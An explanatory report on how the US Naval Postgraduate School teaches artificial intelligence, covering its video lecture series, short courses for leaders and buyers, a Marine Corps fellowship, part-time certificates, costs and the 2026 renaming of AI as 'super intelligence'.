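# Artificial intelligence education at the Naval Postgraduate School: short courses, certificates and degrees

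## The school, its students and the aim of an AI-literate naval workforce

The Naval Postgraduate School (NPS) is the US Navy's graduate university. It has occupied its campus in Monterey, California, since 1951, and it awards master's, engineer's and doctoral degrees in subjects useful to the armed forces. NPS teaches artificial intelligence (AI) through free video lectures, workshops and executive courses for leaders, part-time four-course certificates, and a one-year, full-time master's degree.

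Much of this teaching is for people who will never write an AI program. It aims to give them AI literacy, meaning enough understanding of what AI systems can and cannot do to use, buy or command them sensibly. A smaller group of students learns to design, train and test the systems.

### Who studies there

Officers from every branch of the US uniformed services study at NPS, alongside civilian employees of federal, state and local government and students from many other countries. The Naval Postgraduate School's *Quick Facts* also mentions a limited number of defense contractors and enlisted personnel. Contractors have the narrowest way in. Some can join distance programs in systems engineering and defense product development, according to the Naval Postgraduate School's *Nonresident Education Opportunities (Distance Learning)*. They cannot take the school's general AI certificate, whose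 current description is the Naval Postgraduate School's *Graduate Certificate in Super (formerly Artificial) Intelligence for Military Use*. ("Super intelligence" has been the government's official term for AI since autumn 2026.)

Under the rules in the Naval Postgraduate School's *International Academic Programs & Enrollment*, a foreign officer's own government must nominate and sponsor the officer, who cannot apply directly.

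In some ways NPS is an ordinary university. Most of the faculty are civilians, every tenured or tenure-track professor holds a doctorate, and the school says it has the same academic standards as other accredited institutions. Its students set it apart. NPS selects them for professional performance and promotion potential as well as academic record, and it designs its programs "primarily to prepare them for future career assignments", according to the Naval Postgraduate School's *The Institution*. Some of their research is classified. Unlike students at a civilian university, they already have an employer, which usually has a use for the degree in mind.

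NPS also differs from a war college, where officers study strategy and the conduct of campaigns. The Naval War College runs a program on the NPS campus in Monterey, and the Naval Postgraduate School's *Courses* lists its offerings as Strategy & War, Theater Security Decision Making and a two-part course in Joint Maritime Operations. An officer in the NPS AI master's program takes Deep Learning, Computer Vision and Advanced Robotic Systems.

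### Quarters, numbers and credit hours

The academic year has four quarters, and the fall quarter begins in September. NPS identifies each program by a curriculum number. The AI master's degree is 388, and the longer degree in computer science is 368. Some programs have two numbers. The general AI certificate, for example, is 128 for distance students and 129 for students on campus, though both groups take the same classes.

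In the course code CS4324 (Adversarial and Secure Machine Learning), the letters stand for computer science and the first digit gives the level. (Machine learning methods let a program improve at a task using data instead of hand-written rules.) The Naval Postgraduate School's *6.3 Course Designators* lists 3000-level courses as suitable for graduates or advanced undergraduates, 4000-level courses as graduate courses and 5000-level courses as doctoral. The AI faculty describe the 3000 level as introductory graduate work and the 4000 level as advanced. The digit is an imperfect guide to difficulty, since CS4000, the video survey that opens the AI certificate, is a broad overview for people who may have no technical background.

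The figures after a course title give its weekly lecture and laboratory hours, so (4-1) means four lecture hours and one laboratory hour. A laboratory hour earns half as much credit as a lecture hour. The AI certificate, for example, has three courses at (4-0) and one at (0-2), which add up to 13 credit hours because the two laboratory hours count as one.

The Naval Postgraduate School's *6.1.3 Credit Hour Policy* requires one hour of class and at least two hours of outside study per credit every week for ten to twelve weeks. A four-credit course therefore takes at least twelve hours a week, though the AI certificate's teachers tell applicants to expect about ten. Either is a serious commitment for most distance students, who have full-time jobs and take their courses by video from wherever they are posted. Distance certificates typically consist of four courses and distance master's degrees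 of 12 to 16. Resident students live in Monterey and study full-time. The AI master's degree consists of 21 courses over four quarters.

### Who pays, and what an officer owes afterwards

The Naval Postgraduate School's *Tuition* states that students cannot fund their own places or use the G.I. Bill, the federal education benefit for service members and veterans. Eligible active-duty members of the Navy and Marine Corps take "mission-funded" seats, for which neither they nor their commands pay tuition. All other U.S. students need a command, federal agency or contracting company to sponsor them by signing an agreement with the school and paying their tuition.

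The rate for resident students in fiscal years 2025 and 2026 was $6,750 a quarter, or $27,000 for a four-quarter program. Distance rates vary by curriculum, and a separate office handles international students. The sponsor has to pay before each quarter starts. If the payment is late, the student cannot take part in coursework and may lose their place. A civilian who changes employer mid-degree may need a new agreement. For an Air Force captain or a civilian engineer, finding a budget holder willing to pay can therefore matter as much as having a strong transcript.

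The sponsoring command's needs also help determine whether a student in the AI master's program writes a thesis, completes a shorter capstone project or takes specialized electives, according to the Naval Postgraduate School's *NPS Launches New Master's in Artificial Intelligence Focused on Warfighter Needs*. Naval Information Forces, a Navy command, sponsored the first class.

Tuition is free, but officers who accept orders to a graduate education program must serve on active duty after they finish. Each service sets and tracks its own rule, according to the Naval Postgraduate School's *Prospective Students*. A notice from the Navy's Bureau of Medicine and Surgery to its own officers (BUMED, 2023) generally requires three years of service for the first year of study and six months for each further six months of study, or four years for a two-year degree. The notice caps the obligation for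 education at NPS at three years, so a two-year degree there carries one year less than the general rule would require.

NPS attaches the same reminder about active duty to its *Artificial Intelligence for Military Use Certificate*, a distance program that takes about 12 months. The reminder is for officers who accept orders to a program, and an officer who studies in the evenings may have no such orders. Part-time students should therefore ask whether it applies to them before they enroll.

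### The demand, and the AI Task Force

Pentagon leaders want AI in daily use across the force. When the Secretary of War announced GenAI.mil, the department's generative AI initiative, he directed that "AI should be in your battle rhythm every single day." Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, has said applied AI will turn the department into an "AI-First" organization. Vice Admiral Michael Vernazza of Naval Information Forces wants leaders who can employ AI "decisively and at scale across the fleet". Gurminder Singh, who chairs the NPS computer science department, describes the effort as a race with China.

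These are arguments from urgency. The announcement in which NPS collected them contains no estimate of how many officers the Navy needs with each kind of AI knowledge, and the kinds are quite different. The AI certificate, which requires no programming, is meant to help people make good decisions about procuring and applying the technology. The master's degree is for people who will develop, assess and deploy AI systems, and its students are expected to start with a grounding in computer science. Mathias Kölsch, who teaches in the department, says both groups need to understand AI's difficulties. According to the Naval Postgraduate School, he means both the danger of relying on a system's output and the expense of introducing a new system.

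To coordinate its work NPS launched an AI Task Force in early 2025, led by Randy Pugh, a retired Marine colonel and the school's vice provost for warfare studies. NPS gives the Task Force three lines of effort: AI education, problem-solving and technology infrastructure. The Naval Postgraduate School Foundation, a nonprofit that raises private money for the school, counts five in the Naval Postgraduate School Foundation's *Accelerating AI at NPS*:

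- an "AI-Ready Naval Workforce"
- secure computing infrastructure that can grow
- applied research and prototypes
- collaboration among naval organizations
- support for the priorities of the combatant commands and the naval services

The two lists are compatible, since the Foundation's last three items could all count as problem-solving. More surprisingly, the Task Force's mission statement does not mention education. The Naval Postgraduate School's *The AI Task Force at NPS* describes the mission as speeding up the "research, development, deployment, and integration" of AI for military use.

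The Task Force also supports teaching. Together with the academic council, it accelerated the new master's degree, and it promotes introductory lectures that NPS updated in February 2026. But much of the visible money has gone into machines and projects. The chipmaker NVIDIA donated a DGX GB300 supercomputer, and the Foundation paid to install it. The Foundation also funds research by teams of faculty and students, including a low-cost interceptor against drones and a tool that helps commanders analyze their units' readiness. Students who work on such projects presumably learn a good deal, but they are a small part of a naval workforce.

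Enrollment and completion figures would show how many people NPS had reached, but not whether they had become AI-literate, because a person can finish a course and still trust a bad system. Testing officers' judgment before and after a course would give better evidence. An instructor could give them a supplier's claims for a target-recognition program, hide a flaw in the description of how the supplier tested it, and count how many officers find the flaw.

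To evaluate the master's degree, the Navy would need to know which billets (specific jobs in a unit) require advanced knowledge of AI, how many of them NPS graduates fill, and whether those graduates use what they learned. That evidence cannot exist yet because NPS scheduled the first class to start in July 2026 and the program lasts four quarters.

### From "artificial" to "super" intelligence

The current NPS catalog lists the AI master's degree as a Master of Science in Super Intelligence. The program and its curriculum number are unchanged, and NPS uses "super intelligence", or SI, to mean AI in its titles.

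The change began in September 2026, when President Trump signed an executive order that requires federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in official correspondence, websites, reports and job titles. The Navy followed in October and was one of the first services to make the new term mandatory, according to Simkins's *A 'super' rebrand* (2026). On November 13 the Pentagon renamed its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office the Super Intelligence Office. Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026) reports that the office's existing programs and partnerships continue, and that its mission is now to enable an "SI-First" military. NPS developed a short course for defense leaders with that office in 2022.

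Researchers normally reserve "superintelligence" for hypothetical systems that surpass human general intelligence, and some experts call the government's use of the term "more aspirational than accurate", according to Terrill (2026) in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*. Vincent (2026) reported in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that the order does not mark a technical milestone and cannot change existing AI regulations without legislation from Congress.

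The other complaint is about openness, and it would apply whatever the office was called. When the Pentagon office changed its name, it also redesigned its website, and the leadership page now lists only two officials. Vincent could not get spokespeople to confirm who runs the Maven Smart System, the department's main AI platform for command and control. Savan Kong, a former Pentagon official, objected that this "isn't a minor detail".

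NPS has changed the names but not the substance of its teaching. The AI certificate has the same four course numbers and weekly hours as in the school's older *Graduate Certificate in Artificial Intelligence for Military Use*, and nearly the same topics. In the list of topics, "social artificial intelligence" has become "social super intelligence". The stated credit-hour total has dropped from 14 to 13, apparently because the school now counts CS4000 as one credit instead of two.

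The master's degree has changed a little more since the Naval Postgraduate School (2025) described it in December 2025. NPS has replaced a Naval AI Hackathon with an Emerging Technologies Hackathon of the same length. Students who need a mathematics refresher now take a different, lower-level course. Some courses have moved to other quarters, and a couple have slightly different hours. These look like ordinary adjustments to a new program, and none introduces material on superintelligence in the researchers' sense. The catalog entry, the Naval Postgraduate School's *Super Intelligence*, appears to have been edited by search-and-replace, because it refers to the computer science degree "with an super-intelligence specialization".

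## Short courses for leaders, acquisition staff and whole commands

NPS also teaches AI to people who have no time for a degree or a certificate. Its offerings range from a free half-hour video to a five-month fellowship, for which the Marine Corps had selected 13 people by June 2026. They include one-day workshops at naval bases, a three-day course for generals, admirals and senior civilians, and several options for people who buy AI systems.

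### Harnessing AI, the free video lectures

Harnessing AI is a seminar developed by Peter Denning, a computer scientist at NPS, which holds it on the Monterey campus and puts recordings online. Each session has a five-minute introduction, a 30-minute lecture and 15 minutes of questions, according to NPS's *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence*. Some NPS students take it for credit as CS4000, and everyone else can watch for free. The series suits people who want a broad survey and have about ten hours, or who need only one topic, such as logistics.

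The Naval Postgraduate School's *Harnessing AI* (2019) lists 20 lectures in the first version. Version 2.0, released in February 2022, had 22 lectures by 18 faculty members (Weston, *HAI 2.0*, 2022). Version 3.0 is a featured playlist in the school's *NPS Videos*. The current version, 4.0, dates from early 2026 and has 21 lectures, which the school's *Harnessing AI Course* (2026) summarizes. The school's online listing, *Harnessing AI*, still describes 22 lectures, so a newcomer can easily end up with the wrong version. The listing also estimates that the series takes one hour, which is only enough time for two lectures.

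Version 4.0 has lectures on military intelligence, targeting and wargaming, none of which appear in the Naval Postgraduate School's *Harnessing AI* (2021). It no longer has the lecture on natural language, which used Alexa and Siri as examples. NPS has not replaced that lecture with one on large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. LLMs do come up in the lectures on neural networks, reinforcement learning, computer vision and cybersecurity. The lack of a dedicated lecture is strange, since an LLM is probably the first kind of AI that most officers will use at work.

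### Ranking machines by how they learn

The course sorts AI machines by "learning power", an idea that Denning and Lewis, in *Intelligence May Not Be Computable*, introduced in 2019. One machine has more learning power than another if, in a reasonable time, it can learn to do some tasks that the other cannot. The version in Denning and Lewis (2024), *An AI Learning Hierarchy*, has eight levels:

| Level | Kind of machine | How it works | Example |
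|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Basic automation | Does what its designers built it to do and learns nothing new | An FM radio that locks on to a station |
| 1 | Rule-based systems | Applies logical rules that programmers wrote | Deep Blue, the 1997 chess computer |
| 2 | Supervised learning | Adjusts itself to fit examples that come with the right answers | Face recognition |
| 3 | Unsupervised learning | Sorts data into groups that nobody specified in advance | A program that classified stars |
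| 4 | Generative AI | Predicts the next word from patterns in a huge body of text | ChatGPT |
| 5 | Reinforcement learning | Plays many rounds and keeps the moves that lead to wins | AlphaZero, which taught itself chess and Go |
| 6 | Human-machine interaction | Combines human judgment with machine computation | Chess teams of a person and a program |
| 7 | Aspirational AI | Would think, feel or be conscious | None exists |

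Version 4.0 counts seven varieties of existing machine, presumably levels 0 to 6.

The hierarchy is useful because different kinds of AI system fail in different ways. A rule-based system fails where experts cannot state their expertise as rules. A neural network trained on labeled examples may give a wildly wrong answer when the input changes slightly, and its answers are hard or impossible to explain. An LLM can write fluent nonsense. A buyer who asks how a supplier built or trained its product will therefore have a good idea of what to test.

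The levels are less tidy than the table suggests. ChatGPT is a level 4 machine that its makers finished with level 5 methods, and level 6 looks more like a way of working than a kind of learning. In *Hierarchy of Learning*, a reader, A. Louise Perkins, called the hierarchy admirable and useful, but only a first step that the whole research community should vet. Denning and Lewis replied that the levels overlap, and that they meant to classify machines without having to define intelligence.

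### Cutting through the hype

Denning says that overselling AI "is not safe for the national defense" because it tempts planners to expect more than the technology can deliver. Weston quotes him as saying that the lectures "can dispel the hype". In the closing lecture of version 4.0, Denning concludes that "we currently have no intelligent machines", but that we do have machines that can rapidly learn to do complex human tasks. The 2019 course ended with almost the same sentence, the main difference being that it had six varieties of machine and version 4.0 has seven.

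AI has changed much more than that. By late 2026, AI systems were proving theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, and finishing software tasks that would take a skilled programmer a day or more. If an intelligent machine is one that can solve hard, unfamiliar problems, the closing sentence is out of date.

Denning sets out a different standard in his book *Turing's Mistake*. The publisher's announcement, *True human-level AI may be forever out of reach*, summarizes the argument. He argues that much of what people know is tacit, meaning they cannot put it into words. His examples include common sense, performance skills and culture. A virtuoso violinist, for instance, can play beautifully but cannot tell a pupil how. Computers can process only encoded information, and nobody knows how to encode tacit knowledge, so computers cannot acquire it. As evidence, Denning cites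 Cyc, a project that spent 40 years compiling 25 million entries of common-sense knowledge and still could not make expert systems as good as experts.

The last step of the argument is the weak one, because a machine can acquire an ability without anyone writing down how it works. The course's own example is face recognition, which nobody can describe as a set of rules, yet a neural network learns to name faces after seeing enough labeled images. Cyc's failure is good evidence against building a mind out of written propositions, but much weaker evidence about systems that learn from examples.

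Denning might answer that the network's knowledge is nothing like ours. He thinks neural networks form their own tacit knowledge, which humans cannot read. He expects networks of AI agents to develop a "machine intelligence" that falls short of human general intelligence but can still cause severe problems. This position is more careful than the one at the end of the course.

The hierarchy cannot settle the matter either. Denning and Lewis write that it shows that no machine built so far has any intelligence. But they also stress that their definition of learning power does not rely on any notion of intelligence, so a ranking based on it cannot show which machines lack intelligence.

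Denning's closing line helps only against overrating AI. Neil Rowe's lecture on aspirational AI is more balanced. Rowe, another NPS computer scientist, criticizes skeptics for claiming that AI could not do things that it later did, and for not explaining how brains could be fundamentally different from machines. He also criticizes enthusiasts for overrating AI's accomplishments and glossing over its failures. Officers need both warnings because overrating AI may lead them to trust a bad targeting system, while underrating it may leave them unprepared for an enemy's good one.

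### Lectures for commanders and project managers

Most of the practical lectures would be just as useful if Denning were wrong about intelligence. In the targeting lecture, Randy Pugh, who leads the AI Task Force, covers the process from finding and tracking a target to engaging it and assessing the result. AI speeds up every step, and Pugh is concerned about how this affects human judgment, which he considers critical to the process.

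The ethics lecture has become more philosophical since 2019, when B.J. Strawser asked, among other things, whether the programmer of an AI tool used in a military operation is a combatant. He now asks whether AI's moral problems are inherent or depend on context. He uses thought experiments about a racist soldier and a sociopathic killer to ask whether a killer's reasons matter morally, a question that is hard to apply to a weapon that may have no reasons. He also covers the "responsibility gap", the philosopher Robert Sparrow's argument that when an autonomous weapon does something terrible, there may be nobody we can fairly blame. The deepest worry in the lecture is that AI will make war so cheap and easy that countries fight unjust wars more often. Strawser offers no clear solution.

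Denning's lecture on trust is about how countries compete for advantage without provoking a full war. AI increasingly helps to plan such actions, but it can make serious mistakes if an adversary attacks it, its training data contain hidden biases, or the technology is fragile. A bad enough mistake could start a war.

Rene Rendon teaches the lecture on managing AI projects. Unlike traditional projects, which move through planned phases and milestones in sequence, AI projects depend on data that keep changing, so the team has to keep adapting the model. One of Rendon's examples is a system that predicts when weapons will need unscheduled maintenance. A contract that ends on delivery day is therefore a poor way to buy such a system. In version 2.0, Rendon also called it a "myth" that AI projects need strong managers but not strong AI specialists.

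The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, then the Pentagon's AI office, used the videos in its own education programs. Weston also reports that the course is popular with NPS students and quotes Rowe as saying they discover that AI "does not solve all problems". These signs are encouraging, but Weston gives no viewing figures or test results.

### One-day workshops for whole commands

NPS teams also travel to major Navy and Marine Corps hubs to give "AI 101" and prompt-engineering workshops, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *NPS Launches Fast-Track AI Master's to Close Fleet Skills Gap*. Prompt engineering means writing instructions that get useful results from an LLM. The workshops suit commands that want to train many employees without sending them to Monterey.

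In February 2026 NPS taught staff of Naval Supply Systems Command Weapon Systems Support, which manages supplies for almost 300 ships, 92 submarines and 3,700 aircraft. The course, "What is AI and What Can it do for me?", ran for a day in Philadelphia and a day in Mechanicsburg, Pennsylvania. *Naval Postgraduate School Provides AI Workshop for NAVSUP WSS* (Jones, 2026) reports that the course covered the history of AI, how it works, its types, operational security and responsible use. The second half of the day had demonstrations and hands-on exercises.

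Tishia Miller, who leads the command's AI innovation team, wanted the day to help employees recognize AI's risks and limitations as well as its opportunities. She also wanted to get them "excited" and to ease fears that AI would take their jobs. These aims can conflict, because an excited beginner may be less inclined to check AI's output.

Jones quotes one attendee, a program analyst named Dmitry Leiderman, who found the exercises useful and expected AI to help him compile reports and prepare meeting agendas. His comments are good evidence that he liked the course and some evidence that he learned from it, but they do not show whether he changed how he works. Jones does not say how many people attended. The command could learn more with little effort by asking attendees a few months later how they use AI and checking a sample of their AI-assisted reports for errors.

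### The three-day course for senior leaders

NPS first taught its executive course on June 7–9, 2022, to about two dozen generals, admirals and senior civilians. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office directed its development. NPS worked with Stanford University, which hosted one of the three days, and the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon organization in Silicon Valley. The course is now called "Leading Data and AI-enabled Organizations."

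The subjects in 2022 included neural networks, military ethics, program management, human-machine teaming and classified AI projects, according to Schehl (2022), in *NPS, Partners Develop Executive Course on AI/ML Foundations for Senior Leaders*. Three Silicon Valley entrepreneurs also spoke. Three days is too short to master all this, and Ann Rondeau, then NPS president, told the first class that they did not all need to. She wanted them to "be able to ask those hard questions" and to bring their teams together. The Naval Postgraduate School's *Leading Data and AI-Enabled Organizations* has a similarly modest goal of "executive-level exposure" to AI and machine learning.

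About 400 leaders have taken the course since 2022, according to the news site MeriTalk. They may not all have studied at NPS, because the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory also teach it. CDAO's *Leading Data and AI-Enabled Organizations* lists 13 sessions from January to May 2024, only four of them at NPS.

Two Air Force generals who attended the first class praised it. Major General Mark Slocum called it "uniquely valuable" because it took the perspective of a leader. Stacey Hawkins said it had sped up his colleagues' efforts to bring AI into their command, but he did not name a project or decision that had changed.

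In group exercises, participants connect the lessons to obstacles in their own organizations. Mathias Kölsch, who led the course's development at NPS, told MeriTalk that this exchange "has proven really, really effective" at speeding up adoption. He may be right, but he is not a neutral judge, and the article gives no example of a system that a command adopted because of the course. Adoption is also an incomplete measure of success, because a general who learns to ask hard questions should sometimes cancel a bad AI project. A follow-up survey ought to count the projects leaders stopped as well as those they started.

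### What NPS offers people who buy AI

Acquisition staff decide what the armed forces buy, write the requirements and manage the contracts. In September 2020 Mark Esper, then secretary of defense, announced a six-week pilot course for more than 80 of them, of all ranks and grades. The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center was to develop it with NPS and the Defense Acquisition University, which trains the Pentagon's buyers.

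Esper said the trainees would learn to apply AI and data science skills to military operations, and that the department planned to request money to expand the effort. *Naval Postgraduate School Data Science, AI Certificate Programs Support Workforce Development* (Chagoya, 2020) reports that Harnessing AI helped make possible the school's part in the pilot. The article describes a course still in development, so it includes no syllabus or results. The figure of 80 is the planned enrollment, not a count of graduates.

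NPS has several other offerings for acquisition staff. The Naval Postgraduate School's *Artificial Intelligence (Short Course)* describes the one closest to a practical introduction, a three-day course taught by Rowe at the Hawaii campus. Students learn to identify tasks that suit AI, compare standard models and recognize the pitfalls of AI projects, and the course covers testing. The listing has no upcoming dates. It also describes generative AI as a "logical" model, in contrast to neural networks. But LLMs are neural networks, and a buyer who thought otherwise might expect them to reason by fixed rules and so not test them for fabrication.

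Rendon's lecture is the quickest way to learn how AI projects differ from other projects. The Naval Postgraduate School's *Developing Artificial Intelligence in Defense Programs*, a webinar by four acquisition researchers, covers methods for managing the purchase of AI systems in more depth. *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026) offers program managers a framework for the newer problem of adopting AI at the "wartime speeds" the Pentagon demands while complying with binding provisions in the 2026 defense authorization act.

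These materials may well help a program manager who seeks them out, but a video, a webinar and a research paper do not give students feedback on their decisions. Acquisition staff who want sustained teaching can take the year-long, part-time AI certificate. A six-week course would fill the gap between the certificate and the three-day Hawaii course.

### The Marine Corps AI Fellowship

The Marine Corps and NPS started a joint AI fellowship in August 2025. It suits someone who has a problem at work that AI might solve and a commander willing to let them spend five months on it. Christopher Paul, who holds the Marine Corps chair for information at NPS, leads the program and modeled it on an Air Force fellowship at MIT. According to the school's *Marines Pilot Artificial Intelligence Fellowship at NPS*, fellows receive tailored teaching, faculty and industry mentors, and the chance to build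 a prototype for their own command.

The U.S. Marine Corps' *FY26-2 ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE FELLOWSHIP PROGRAMS* (2026) sets out the rules for the third group. Applicants can be enlisted Marines ranked corporal or above, officers up to lieutenant colonel, or civilian employees in grades 5 to 14. They need an unclassified project, their command's endorsement, and access to the necessary data or a reasonable expectation of getting it. Fellows telework every day and visit Monterey three times. Their command pays only for the travel, about $5,000, which is less than a resident student's tuition for one quarter. To graduate, fellows must write a research paper of publishable quality.

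The first group of five presented its work in January 2026. Captain Stephen Steckler, who tests new equipment for the Marine Corps, built a system that uses LLMs to help with cybersecurity testing. It lets analysts use existing commercial security tools in plain English through a single interface, and Steckler designed it for classified networks with no outside connection. Corporal Joe Sadler, who works in a maintenance facility at Camp Pendleton, wanted an LLM-based agent to help with repair paperwork. The Naval Postgraduate School's *Inaugural USMC-NPS AI Fellowship Advances AI Workforce, Applications* describes Sadler as "looking to build" this tool, so it is unclear how much of it worked by January.

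NPS reports an overall accuracy of 93.3 percent for Steckler's system. The figure is hard to interpret without knowing what the tests were, how many he ran and how well human analysts do on them. It also matters whether the errors are false alarms or missed vulnerabilities, because missing a vulnerability may let an enemy in, which is worse than wasting time on a false alarm.

Even so, the fellowship produces better evidence of learning than the shorter courses, because fellows have to build something that experts can inspect. The required papers should add to that evidence if the Marine Corps publishes them. It is harder to tell how much of a fellow's skill came from the fellowship. Steckler already had an NPS degree in computer science, so Sadler's finished tool might be better evidence of what a beginner can learn in five months.

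The program has continued on a small scale. The U.S. Marine Corps' *2026.1 ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE FELLOWSHIP SELECTION RESULTS* (2025) names five people for a second group, which began in January 2026. The U.S. Marine Corps' *FY26-2 ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE FELLOWSHIP SELECTION RESULTS* (2026) names three people for a third group, whose last visit to Monterey was due in early November.

Thirteen fellows can do little by themselves to raise AI literacy across the Marine Corps, but a tool that spreads from one command to others could help thousands of people. Colonel Pedro Ortiz, who works with the Marine Corps Software Factory, said in January that the factory could one day turn fellows' prototypes into software for the whole service. NPS did not report that the factory had done so with any of the prototypes, or that Steckler's and Sadler's own commands had started using their tools.

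## Part-time certificates in AI and data science

The certificate in AI for Military Use (curricula 128 and 129) is the main way to earn graduate credit in AI at NPS while keeping a job. Students take four courses over a year, mostly by live video in the evening. The Operations Research Department offers a more technical certificate (curriculum 269), but only to students in residence. Its part-time counterpart is the Data Science certificate (curriculum 268).

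### Who can take the AI certificate

The certificate is for people who buy or use AI systems, so applicants do not need to know how to program, though those who can may use the skill in their projects. Applicants need a bachelor's degree and some high-school algebra.

The Naval Postgraduate School accepts members of the U.S. military, federal employees and students on the Monterey campus. It no longer accepts contractors, who were eligible under its 2024 catalog.

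Applications open on October 1 for the spring quarter and on April 1 for the fall quarter, and close when the cohort is full. The same description also mentions a mid-January cutoff for spring and says that a fall offering may run only "in some years", so a fall start is worth confirming. Civilians and members of other services have another reason to apply early, because in 2024 they could have only the seats that active-duty sailors and Marines had not filled, according to a message to naval personnel, *Naval Postgraduate School* (2024).

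### The four courses

**CS4000, Harnessing Super Intelligence.** In the first quarter, students watch the Harnessing AI lectures whenever they like, do weekly exercises and write a final report. The course has no prerequisite or enrollment limit, and people can take it without the rest of the certificate. One aim listed in the Naval Postgraduate School's *CS4000 Harnessing Super Intelligence* is to distinguish "hype from reality".

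The second course, **CS3331, Basics of Applied Super Intelligence**, covers ways to store facts so that a program can reason with them, logical and probabilistic reasoning, systems of interacting software agents, and heuristic search, which uses rules of thumb to avoid checking every possible solution. The Naval Postgraduate School's current catalog lists it as *CS3331 Basics of Applied Special Intelligence*, where "Special" is apparently a mistake for "Super". According to the entry, graduates should be able to decide when AI is appropriate "at all".

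In the summer of 2025, students had three homework assignments, three quizzes and a project, according to the Naval Postgraduate School's *Basics of Applied Artificial Intelligence* (2025). They traced algorithms on paper and could run examples in Weka, a free machine-learning program. For the project, they spent at least 15 hours studying an AI capability that a customer could use. They were not allowed to copy homework answers from ChatGPT.

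The 2025 outline puts LLMs in the unit on reasoning about facts, next to logic programming, and neural networks in a separate unit on numerical methods. The three-day Hawaii course has the same odd division. Students may not see that LLMs are neural networks until the third course, which covers transformers, the kind of network behind most LLMs.

The Naval Postgraduate School's *Applied Machine Learning* (CS3332) pairs each method with military uses. Students study decision trees, which sort cases through a chain of simple tests, alongside lethal autonomous systems. They study neural networks with computer vision and predictive maintenance, and reinforcement learning with robots. Students may use a calculator but not a spreadsheet, and must write out every step.

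One of the methods is Bayesian reasoning, which updates a probability as evidence arrives. Suppose a program flags 90 percent of mines but also 5 percent of harmless objects, and one object in a hundred is a mine. Among 1,000 objects, it flags nine of the ten mines and about 50 of the 990 harmless objects, so only nine of its 59 alarms, or about 15 percent, are real. The supplier could truthfully advertise a 90 percent detection rate, but a buyer who can do this calculation will ask about false alarms.

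In the last course, **CS4333, Current Directions in Super Intelligence**, students read and present papers on data management, advanced neural networks, explainability, ethics, privacy and law. An older syllabus, the Naval Postgraduate School's *Current Directions in Artificial Intelligence*, has two weeks on attacks that fool AI systems, for example by slightly altering an image, and two weeks on testing, including tables that count each kind of right and wrong answer. This may be the most valuable material for a buyer, and a student who drops out after three quarters misses most of it.

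Grades are weak evidence of what students have learned. The median quiz score in CS3331 is about 70 percent, but the median course grade is between A− and B+, and Neil Rowe, who teaches the course, rarely gives less than a B. A certificate therefore shows that a student did a year of demanding work, but the project reports would be better evidence of whether the student can judge a real system.

### Thirteen credits and about 360 hours

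Each of the last three courses has four hours of lectures a week and needs about six hours of work outside class. The 2025 schedule for CS3331 ran for 11 weeks, and at that length the sum is:

- three courses × 10 hours × 11 weeks = 330 hours
- CS4000: 2 hours × 11 weeks = 22 hours

The total is 352 hours, close to the school's estimate of 360. Eight of the certificate's 13 credits are at the 3000 level and five are at the 4000 level.

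The estimate may be low. Under the school's general credit policy, 13 credits at three hours a week each for 11 weeks would take 429 hours. The workload also rises from about two hours a week in the first quarter to about ten in the second, so a student who easily fits CS4000 around a job may not be able to fit in the rest.

Live classes have met on Tuesdays and Thursdays from 5 to 7 p.m. Pacific time. They start at 8 p.m. in Norfolk and, in summer, at 2 a.m. the next day in Naples and 9 a.m. the next day in Japan. NPS records the classes for people who miss them. In 2025 Rowe asked those students to watch the recordings within a few days because the homework and quizzes had fixed dates.

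### What it costs

The certificate is free for active-duty members of the Navy and Marine Corps and for resident students. Everyone else pays $3,500 per course, or $14,000 for the four-course certificate, according to the Naval Postgraduate School's online listing. The department's current description gives tuition only as "$3500 for everyone else", which could mean the price of one course or of all four. The school's Tuition Office publishes no figure that could confirm the price and sends applicants to the distance learning website.

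The Naval Postgraduate School previously listed a price of $2,700 per course, so the four-course certificate now costs $3,200 more than it did then. A sponsor pays slightly more for these four courses than for two full quarters of resident study, but its employee stays at work while taking them.

The 2024 message also requires students to buy their own textbooks, and Navy personnel to agree to stay on active duty for one year after they finish. They can serve that year at the same time as any other obligation, so an officer who already owes three years would owe nothing extra. Students who drop out may still owe the year, since a U.S. Navy announcement for the spring 2019 intake applied it to those who withdrew as well as those who finished.

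### What can go wrong

Rowe's department warns that students deployed on a ship generally do not have enough time for a certificate course. A student who deploys, falls ill or has another good reason can ask the Admissions Office to pause the program, and admission remains valid for three years. But the pause may last longer than the deployment, because each course follows the cohort's calendar. A student who misses CS3331 in the summer would have to wait until winter if NPS runs a fall cohort, and until the next summer if it does not.

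Weak mathematics is harder to fix. Before the courses start, NPS sends admitted students a test with answers. It can show them what to revise, but they mark it themselves and don't have to pass it. In its December 2025 description, NPS calls the certificate "broad and mostly nontechnical", which might reassure a nervous applicant too much. The homework for CS3332 is a better guide to the difficulty.

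After the department selects a sponsored applicant, the Naval Postgraduate School checks that the sponsoring agency has an active support agreement, which for federal agencies is Form 7600A. The school may delay or refuse admission if there is no active agreement. It does not accept government purchase cards or the SF-182, a standard federal training form, and it gives no refund once a quarter has begun.

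The sponsor must pay for each quarter from the budget for the fiscal year in which the quarter begins. The fall quarter begins in September and the federal fiscal year ends on September 30, so a command that plans to pay for fall classes from its new October budget will be too late.

### Data science for people who program

Curriculum 269 is the certificate in Operational Data Science and Statistical Machine Learning. The Naval Postgraduate School's *Operational Data Science and Statistical Machine Learning Certificate* requires a background in statistics and experience with a programming language, and reserves the program for resident students already admitted to another curriculum. It takes 12 months and has five courses:

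- OA3801 covers data structures and algorithms, with programming assignments every week.
- OA3802 covers databases, collecting data from websites, and running Python on the school's computing clusters.
- OA4106 uses R, a language for statistics, to analyze data from defense problems.
- OA4118 covers deep neural networks, combinations of decision trees, and language processing, again in R.
- OA4820 consists of case studies in defense analytics.

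The department insists that analysts be able to "do computationally" as well as think computationally, which means working directly in languages such as R and Python and not only in ready-made tools. The reason is that analysts who can read the code can find out why a result looks wrong, instead of having to trust the tool or give up on it. LLMs can now write much of this code, but someone still has to check it.

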